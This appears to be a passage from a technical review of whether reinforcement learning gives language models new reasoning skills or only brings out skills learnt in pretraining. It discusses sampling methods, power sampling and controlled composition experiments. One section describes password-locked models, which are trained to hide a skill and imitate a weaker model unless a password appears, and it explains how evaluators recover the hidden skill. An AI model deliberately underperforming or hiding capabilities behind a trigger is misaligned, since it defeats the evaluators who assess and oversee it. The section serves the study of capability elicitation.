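To find out where the effect came from, they kept the prompt fixed and changed the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, the text its developers select for late pretraining. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated mid-training. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The effect comes from the documents in which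 the model has seen the word and depends little on the word's meaning.

This is strong evidence of elicitation, but it complicates the idea of a pretraining ceiling because Olmo's developers had put worked reasoning into its pretraining data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary web text would have been enough to teach the skill. None of the openings Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama may lack the skill, or another prompt may bring it out.

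Forcing a base model's answer to open with particular words recovers less of the trained model's advantage on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. Opening with "Alright" raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 13.2%, while "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6%. The trained model reached 19.3%. It also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model does. However, a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers cut its success rate to 4.5%, so the word seems to help only where there is something to reconsider.

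The hybrid from the last section, which uses the trained model's token wherever the trained and base models' first choices differ, was correct on 18.4% of attempts. In 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. But the hybrid's score isn't a lower bound on the base model's skill, because the trained model chooses roughly 250 of the approximately 6,200 tokens in an average answer.

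### Best-of-n and its scorer

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the user submits the one a scorer ranks highest. That answer can be correct only if at least one of the n is, so best-of-n accuracy cannot exceed pass@n on the same samples. The two are equal if the scorer ranks a correct answer first whenever there is one.

Scorer errors matter more as n grows. Suppose our small base model multiplies correctly 4% of the time. The scorer accepts every correct product and 5% of wrong ones, then picks an accepted answer at random. With ten answers, best-of-n succeeds 27% of the time and pass@n is 34%. With a hundred answers, best-of-n reaches 45% and pass@n 98%. More samples don't improve best-of-n further, because the proportion of accepted answers that are correct stays at about 45%.

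*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found a gap of this kind by drawing up to 10,000 answers to each problem. On MATH problems, the pass@k of Llama-3 models rose above 95%. But with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, majority voting and reward models (networks trained to score answers) stopped improving after a few hundred samples, with around 40% of the problems solved. Extra samples helped much more where automatic tests could identify a correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an instruction-tuned coding model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

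Their results for Pythia, a family of true base models, suggest that pass@k can also overstate capability. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so lucky guesses could account for much of the 57%, whereas a CodeContests program has to pass a series of tests.

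There is also a limit on how far best-of-n can move a model's output. Assume that no two answers tie, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Real models do produce repeated and tied answers, and Beirami and colleagues proved in 2024 that the formula is then an upper bound on the divergence for every scorer. For n = 1,024, the bound is about 5.9. Turning a one-in-a-billion answer into a near certainty takes a divergence of about log 10⁹, or 20.7, so best-of-n would need at least about 2.7 billion samples. Training that produces a divergence well above 5.9 has changed the model more than best-of-1,024 could. But the extra change need not be a new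 skill, since a change of style over a long answer can also produce a large divergence.

### Power sampling

The base model can also act as its own scorer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to draw answers from the power distribution,

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α,

where p is the base model's distribution and the sum runs over all possible answers. They use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

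Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/4, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with step B and then splits evenly between two endings, so each solution starting with B has a probability of 30%. Low temperature weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so B is picked 84% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so A is picked 61% of the time. It favours steps that lead to one likely ending over steps that lead to many unlikely ones.

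Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it at low temperature. It replaces the old version y with the new version y′ with probability

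min{1, [p(y′)^α q(y|y′)] / [p(y)^α q(y′|y)]},

where q(y′|y) is the chance of proposing y′ when the current version is y. Likelier versions tend to survive, and the program never learns whether an answer is correct.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one submitted answer. HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions. GRPO is the version trained by reinforcement learning on MATH problems.

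| Base model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

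Power sampling comes within four points of GRPO on MATH-500, but low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points it gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval, but GRPO had trained only on mathematics, so this doesn't show that power sampling would beat reinforcement learning on code. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned, and GRPO lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so GRPO is a poor baseline for that model.

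The bound has since risen without any change in the weights. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions on tokens where the model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method reached 75.8% on MATH-500 and 42.4% on GPQA, and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler. GRPO's one-point lead on GPQA became a 2.5-point deficit. Both gaps could easily be noise on a test of 198 questions, but a better sampler can remove a skill from the list of those credited to training in this way.

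### Later tests of power sampling

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these gains don't come from the power distribution. They found that at practical compute budgets, the revision procedure accepts almost only more likely versions and then gets stuck. Another sampler, Power-SMC, develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a test with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

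Talwar and colleagues then tried best-of-n with the model's own likelihood as the scorer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% on MATH-500 at low temperature, and 67.2% when they drew several answers and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. When they generated 16 answers in parallel and copied the four most likely every 64 tokens, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. They also fine-tuned the model to match the power distribution, and its answers became far too short, because every extra token makes an answer less probable. The samplers apparently work partly because they don't match that distribution exactly. Their scores are still valid lower bounds, because a lower bound doesn't depend on why the method works.

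How well power sampling works also depends on how the final answer is chosen from the samples. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined it with majority voting and found lower scores in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 10% each, one wrong solution has 14%, and the remaining 56% is scattered over many other wrong answers. A vote over many samples picks the correct answer, by 30% to 14%. At α = 4, the chance that a single sample is correct rises from 30% to 44%, but the probability of the one wrong solution rises to 56%, so it wins the vote.

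The most serious negative result comes from harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested Karan and Du's sampler on AIME with α = 4 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved per attempt.

| Model and exam | Sampling, τ = 0.6 | Greedy | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
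| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one of the four rows, and in that row greedy decoding did about as well. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. On MATH-500, it raised the success rate per attempt by 2 to 4 points. But with eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems under power sampling and 408 under ordinary sampling, so the gain was in reliability rather than in the number of problems solved.

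On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 86% to 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning for Karan and Du's two base models, but only 18% to 27% in the later study. One reason is that Karan and Du measured gains from a baseline sampled at temperature 1, while the later study used a baseline at 0.6. If we measure Karan and Du's gains from their low-temperature scores, the shares fall to 61% and 70%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the choice of models or the strength of the training.

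The AIME result is good evidence that this sampler, with these settings, can't replace RLVR on hard problems, but it doesn't show that the base models lack what they need to solve them. The later study kept the original's 16 blocks per answer but allowed longer answers. If the blocks were equal, each could hold 512 tokens, so the sampler made fewer revisions per token than in the original study.

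### Whether inference compute counts

Power sampling generates about N·T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, where N is the number of revisions per block, T the answer length and B the block length. With N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, the factor is 8.84. A critic could say that a model that needs about nine times the computation doesn't have the same skill as one that answers directly.

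As with sampling budgets, what matters for a particular user is how much computation they have available, and the amount needed falls as methods improve. The approximation in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary decoding but up to ten times faster than the original sampler. For judging what training added, the source of the information matters more than the amount of computation. A sampler that uses only the model's own probabilities has no access to the answers, so any task knowledge it uses must come from the weights. A verifier, however, adds outside information, as the last section showed.

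A result can depend so heavily on search that crediting it to the model is misleading. Suppose a model can't multiply but can reliably tell whether a given product is right. To multiply two three-digit numbers, a program could have the model check each of the nearly one million possible products, then submit the one the model rates most likely to be correct. All the knowledge comes from the model, but it would be more accurate to say that the model can check products and the program can search. The budget should therefore include the computation used by the search.

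Trained models also use extra computation. On the AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained Qwen3-4B averaged 6,504 tokens per answer and the base model 3,248, so the trained model uses about twice as many tokens for the same number of attempts. In a separate run, the trained model solved 19.8% of the problems with one attempt, and the base model solved 20.8% with four attempts and a perfect verifier. At those average lengths, the base model's four attempts would have used about twice as many tokens as the trained model's one.

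## Experiments in which the missing skill is known in advance

When a base model fails under every prompt and decoder tried, it may lack the skill, or the skill may just be hard to elicit. For most models, nobody can tell which, because nobody knows everything the model learnt in pretraining. In controlled experiments, researchers teach a model a skill and then hide it, or teach it the parts of a skill but not how to combine them. Because they know what the model learnt, they can check whether each definition classifies the skill correctly.

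### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For programming, they first improved a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by fine-tuning it on GPT-4's solutions. They then trained it to give good solutions when the password surrounded the problem and to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, when the password was missing. The password contains no information about programming, so any good code that the locked model writes must come from its weights.

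Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would for translation. A password-locked model possesses the skill without exhibiting it, so an evaluator who doesn't know the password sees only the weak behaviour.

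Repeated sampling would underestimate the locked model here. If the imitation were perfect, a thousand answers drawn without the password would be no better than a thousand answers from Pythia-1B, and the evaluator would conclude that the locked model can't solve any problem that Pythia-1B can't. Real imitation is imperfect, so a few good answers may appear. But Greenblatt and colleagues also built an extreme version that, without the password, draws its tokens from a fixed random distribution. No practical number of samples would reveal that this model can program.

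Fine-tuning does much better. On programming, mathematics and code criticism, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. When a model had both programming and mathematics locked, training on examples from one subject usually restored the other too, even if the two had different passwords. Solutions to mathematics problems can hardly teach a model to program, so this is good evidence that the training elicited existing skills rather than teaching new ones.

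It failed in several ways, however:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution and is easier to memorise.
- On code criticism, fine-tuning on reference critiques never brought the model up to its level with the password. Fine-tuning on critiques from the strong model it had learnt to imitate did, so the references were probably hard for it to copy.
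- Demonstrations from Llama-7B, which are often wrong, produced a model better than Llama-7B but still well short of the hidden level, however many demonstrations there were.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the programming skill, but it did worse on mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produced a correct answer to reward. It failed completely on the model with random outputs, so it misses the same kind of hidden skill that repeated sampling misses.

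Naturally hidden skills may be harder to bring out than the skills in these locked models. The models had just practised the strong behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested models that were locked from the beginning, by training transformers with 18 million parameters from scratch on chains of simple functions. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but still only a small number of examples.

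### String functions with the combinations withheld

In the opposite design, the model learns the parts of a skill but not how to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names so that a model can't guess what they do. For example, func_15 puts angle quotes around each character, and func_16 deletes a character that repeats the one before it. The model also has to apply the functions in the right order. If func_16 acts on "aab" first and func_15 second, the result is «a»«b». In the other order it is «a»«a»«b», because the quotes separate the repeated letters.

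Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learnt all 25 functions one at a time. It could see their definitions while generating solutions, but Yuan and colleagues removed the definitions before fine-tuning it on the correct solutions, so it had to memorise what each function name meant. In the second stage, they split the functions into two sets. They trained the model on problems from one set, rewarding each correct final string, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. A Level 2 problem nests two functions, a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on.

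Practising single functions didn't teach the model to combine them. Reinforcement learning on Level 1 problems raised accuracy on those problems to around 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero from Level 3 up. Errors on individual functions can't explain this drop, because a model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time should solve 0.9³, or 73%, of Level 3 problems, which combine three functions, if its errors are independent. When the training included Level 2 problems, accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had never trained on problems at those levels.

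Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct solutions without penalizing wrong ones. When trained this way on the same Level 2 problems, the model scored only 15% at Level 2 and never more than 2.6% at Level 3, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. Another language model classified the answers to Level 3 problems. By its classification, the models without compositional reinforcement learning ignored the nesting more than half the time. After compositional reinforcement learning, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

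A transfer test used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given integers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. A model that had learnt both the basic Countdown skill and the string functions solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions raised this to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself, while training on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that could combine string functions but had never learnt the basic Countdown skill failed completely. So the model had learnt something more general than a list of function pairs, but could apply it only to tasks for which it already had the basic skills.

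The gap between the trained and starting models shrank at Levels 1 and 2 as the number of sampled attempts grew, as it had on real benchmarks. At Level 5 it widened, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill. The result refutes the ceiling claim at 1,024 attempts, at least for this starting model, but a widening gap could also come from reweighting alone. If training raises a success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the gap grows from about 1 point with one attempt to about 90 with 1,024, then falls to nearly zero by 100,000.

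A defender of the ceiling claim can also argue that the combining skill was hidden, not missing. Llama's pretraining code must have included many nested function calls. Fine-tuning on thousands of single-function problems could have trained it to ignore nesting, much as Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to write bad code. The poor result of rejection fine-tuning counts against this, because a locked skill usually came back after a few good demonstrations, but it isn't conclusive because the demonstrations and tasks were different. Asking the original Llama model to evaluate nested calls, with the definitions in the prompt, would be a more direct check.

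### Pretraining on known data

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own models from scratch. This avoided two problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not a base model and whose pretraining data are not public. Each new model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, in which quantities such as the number of elephants in a zoo depend on one another. The researchers varied the difficulty by changing the number of arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the known solution, which excludes the lucky answers that complicate results on AIME.

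In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128, regardless of how difficult the training problems were. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The gains reached 42 points but disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

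This result refutes the ceiling claim at 128 attempts more cleanly than comparisons on released models could, because the experiment starts from a true base model whose training data are known. It may also explain why those comparisons often found no gain at large k. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining had already covered the usual mathematics and programming benchmarks well, leaving little for RLVR to add. This fits their own results, but nobody can confirm it for a model whose pretraining data are secret.

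Pretraining still mattered a great deal. In another experiment, the pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used long problems from both settings. The model didn't learn to solve longer problems in the second setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it did, even with 20 operations. One percent of the 10-billion-token corpus is about 100 million tokens. A supporter of the ceiling claim could fairly say that pretraining determined which skills later training could build. That is a weaker claim than saying that the skills were already there, since the pretraining data contained no long problems in the second setting.

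### Learning from almost no successes

The base model solved the longer problems that Zhang and colleagues used for training just often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the base model appears never to succeed. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model can have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept exactly those tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

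Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. If that means 128 failures on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was below about 0.023% at 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO, rewarding only fully correct programs, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. They then went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

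The long plateau helps explain the jump. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 answers. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give about 35 correct programs, enough for training to start reinforcing them. An evaluator who stopped at 128 attempts per puzzle could easily miss successes that a training run would find.

The result refutes the ceiling claim at 128 attempts for this starting model, but it doesn't contradict the narrower view that RLVR, as developers usually practise it, stays within the starting model's reach. The training failed without partial credit, which gave the model information that a pass-or-fail reward would not have provided. DELTA also found that models trained on its other tasks could handle harder variants and some new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

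### Qu's two measurements

If success depends both on having the parts and on occasionally combining them, an evaluator should measure the two separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes doing so before post-training. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which is close to the accessible support defined earlier. *Atomic primitive coverage* is how reliably it carries out each part when the prompt names the operation and supplies its input. For a problem with parts s₁, …, s_m, this is

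c(x) = min_j q_j(x),

where q_j is the chance of executing part j correctly. Qu uses the minimum because one unreliable part can spoil the whole solution.

If coverage and support are both high, Qu expects reinforcement learning to amplify solutions that the model already finds. If coverage is high and support is low, the model is *composition-limited* and needs to learn to combine the parts. If both are low, it is *acquisition-limited* and probably needs to learn some parts first. High support with low coverage suggests that the evaluator has chosen the wrong parts or tested them badly.

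Qu tested the scheme on two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu prepared three small models in several ways, then trained each version with the same 150 GRPO updates, repeating the training with three random seeds. The table shows the average scores on 150 held-out problems.

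| Training before GRPO | Model | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| | Gemma-3-1B | 63.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3% | 31.1% | 32.2% |
| F alone, then 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
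| | Gemma-3-1B | 2.0% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 39.9% | 55.1% |

The models in the top three rows all executed F and G almost perfectly, but none solved a single combination in 64 attempts at each of the 150 problems. All three therefore had the skill under a definition based on parts, and none had it under one based on sampling. Neither definition distinguishes Gemma from the other two models, yet Gemma learned to solve about half the problems through GRPO, while the other two did not improve.

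A possible explanation is that Gemma could already solve a few of the training prompts. Its training logs show that, before GRPO, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 prompts at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was 6 in 128,000 samples, or about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 samples on the held-out problems would contain 0.45 successes on average, with a 64% chance of containing none. The score of zero was therefore compatible with a small but useful success rate, and the evaluation should have used the training prompts instead of held-out problems. To predict whether reinforcement learning can get started, an evaluator should sample from the training prompts, with the same decoder settings as in training and a comparable number of attempts.

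Qu found the six prompts only after seeing that Gemma had improved, so this explanation still needs a separate test. One could train Gemma again only on prompts that it had failed in a much larger sample, and see whether it still improved. Gemma's pass@1 and pass@64 are almost equal, so in each run it must have solved most problems either nearly always or never. The averages don't show whether Gemma learnt half the problems in every run, or nearly all of them in some runs and none in others.

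The bottom three rows show that a test of parts can fail too. These models were trained on G only inside combinations. They succeeded at G by itself at most 1% of the time, yet some of their complete solutions used it correctly. Qu's coverage measure would class them as acquisition-limited, although GRPO improved all three. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts, and that there is not yet a principled way to choose the thresholds between the classes.

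### Is a new combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of skills as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that training only combined skills the model already had from pretraining. By that standard, a model that can recall times tables and add long columns already has the skill of three-digit multiplication, even if it never gets a product right. The same standard would exclude most of what people call learning, since a student who masters long multiplication also starts with times tables and addition.

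The evidence on how models learn to combine skills is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy on each, and found that the models mostly failed problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part chained calculations to ones with three to five parts, but only if supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some Level 2 problems, so it had successes to build on.

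Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning contributed even less. Their models wrote programs from 119 operations on coloured grids. After supervised training on single operations, reinforcement learning with GRPO left the success rate on two-operation programs at zero. Adding supervised examples of two-operation programs raised pass@64 to as much as 33.6%. GRPO then added only 2.1 points at k = 64 and nothing at k = 256 or above, and it didn't help with programs of three or four operations. These results are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' gains at Levels 3 and 4. But they don't support a ceiling on all post-training, because supervised fine-tuning, which did help, is also a form of post-training.

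Yet *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* found that practice on single operations was enough to make many longer chains solvable. The chance of completing a chain correlated with the product of the chances of getting each step right, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Notation may explain the difference from Yuan and colleagues' result. A chain of algebraic operations looks like ordinary arithmetic, which the models had probably learnt to work through one step at a time. Yuan and colleagues' nested calls to functions with meaningless names may not have prompted models to work step by step.

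If a model solves a chain about as often as the product of its step accuracies predicts, it can already combine the steps, and making them more reliable will help it solve more chains. If it falls far short of that prediction, something else is missing. After practising single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model should have solved 73% of Level 3 problems, but it solved almost none. Qu's models should have solved nearly every combination of F and G, but they also fell far short. In these cases, the training had to supply the ability to combine the steps or uncover an ability that was already there.

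### How small the parts may be

Defining a skill by its parts can also make the ceiling claim trivially true again. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from such gates, including one that multiplies three-digit numbers. A model that can reliably say whether two bits are both 1 therefore has all the parts of multiplication, and of every other finite computation. A network with random weights would fail this test, so this definition is better than one that requires only a nonzero probability. But any model that passed would count as having every computational skill, so no post-training result could contradict the ceiling claim. Very large parts make the claim trivially false instead. If three-digit multiplication is itself a part, a model that learns it from its times tables has gained a new part by definition.

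The evaluator should list a skill's parts before training, along with how the model may combine them and how many it may use. Nobody can then explain away a surprising gain by dividing the parts further. For three-digit multiplication, the list might contain one-digit products, carrying, shifting each partial product to the correct column, and addition. The evaluator tests each part separately, predicts how often the whole calculation should succeed, and compares that prediction with the base model's score.

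Fixing the list of basic skills in advance doesn't determine which skills belong on it, however. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) counts 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions as basic skills, along with ten *routing mechanisms*. If passing an inner function's result to an outer one is on the list, Yuan and colleagues' model lacked a basic skill when its reinforcement learning began, whereas it had them all if the list contains only the string functions. The claim can be refuted under either list, but the lists give different accounts of what the model learnt.

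Problems made from the same parts can also differ greatly in difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree and treated every branch as a possible skill. Their models learnt shallow, balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, lopsided ones. Even among trees of equal depth, the models remained weak at those that branch to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). A model that can subtract may therefore be unable to use subtraction in every arrangement, so an evaluator who lists the parts should list the arrangements too.

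### The limits of toy tasks

Some two-step problems can be solved in one step. Reflecting a grid from left to right and then from top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model that knows the rotation can skip the two reflections. Ma and Anand removed such shortcuts from their data. Their 8-billion-parameter models reached a pass@64 of 18.3% on two-operation problems when trained on programs without shortcuts, compared with 0.6% when trained on programs with them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly drops some of Yuan and colleagues' functions because they duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged. Such shortcuts can't explain Yuan and colleagues' main result, since the model that had practised only single functions could have used them too and still scored near zero at Level 3.

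These tasks are also very small. Qu's problems use two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, so only 22 sequences are possible. Yuan and colleagues used one model with 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' models were far smaller. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing reasoning problems so that the answer to one fed into the next. Training on two-problem chains raised accuracy on three-problem chains for models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, from 58.5% to 78.4% for the largest. This suggests that models can learn to combine skills on tasks other than invented strings, but the researchers did not control the models' pretraining data.

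Researchers seldom know every skill that a real task requires. One mathematician may prove a theorem with algebra and another with a picture, and a model may use a third method that neither would think to test. The experiments can still expose a bad definition, because a definition that misclassifies a deliberately withheld skill can't be trusted on skills whose history is unknown. But a correct result on five-digit strings is weak evidence that the definition will work for proofs or large programs.

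## How much training data and compute it takes to surface a skill

A model that fails under every prompt may still succeed after a little training, as the password-locked models did. An evaluator can therefore ask how much training the base model needs. Let A_b(M) be the model that training method A produces from base model M with budget b. The cost of bringing M to score d on task T is

C_A(M, T, d) = min { b : A_b(M) scores at least d on T }.

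The budget can be measured in training examples, gradient steps (updates to the parameters) or computation. The method covers everything else, including the algorithm, its settings and the source of the data. Under this definition, the base model has the skill if method A brings it to d within a stated budget B. The ceiling claim is false if post-training brings the model to d but method A does not do so within B.

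Scores fluctuate during training, so an evaluator who stops at the step with the highest test score will understate how much training data and compute it takes to surface the skill. It is better to choose the stopping point using separate questions and to average the results over several runs.

### Why the definition needs a budget

Without a limit on training data and compute, the ceiling claim can't be false. Any post-training that brings a model to d is itself fine-tuning that brings the base model to d. A network with random weights would also count as having every skill that any model with its architecture has ever learnt, because pretraining starts from random weights.

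Restricting which parameters training can change doesn't solve this problem. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, built small transformers with random weights and trained only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters and leaves the network. The network that learnt to add ten-digit numbers reached 100% accuracy with about 104,000 trained parameters and 25.2 million left at their random initial values. The networks for addition modulo 199, looking up a value in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance also reached 100%.

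Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before any training, and that the embeddings only make them accessible. This use of "present" is reasonable, but it can't support a pretraining ceiling, because a skill that exists before pretraining doesn't come from it. Their addition network was also trained on 10 million examples, and an evaluator limited to 1,000 would probably have concluded that it couldn't add.

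Embedding-only training failed in some cases. Networks 16 units wide instead of 1,024 got only 26.6% of the additions right. A network with random inner layers memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary pairings, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. Restricting which parameters may change can therefore rule out some skills, but evidently not addition.

A definition of a pretraining ceiling also needs to limit prompts. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points.

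### A thousand examples, or one

The best-known evidence that a little training is enough is the *LIMA* experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not clearly improve the ratings that another language model gave.

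A thousand examples can hardly contain all the facts and vocabulary that such answers use, so most of these must have come from pretraining. But the ratings measure how helpful an answer seems, which depends heavily on style and format, so they don't show that 1,000 examples are enough for a high score on, say, competition mathematics.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model whose pretraining emphasised mathematics, using one problem repeatedly. Training on the best single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

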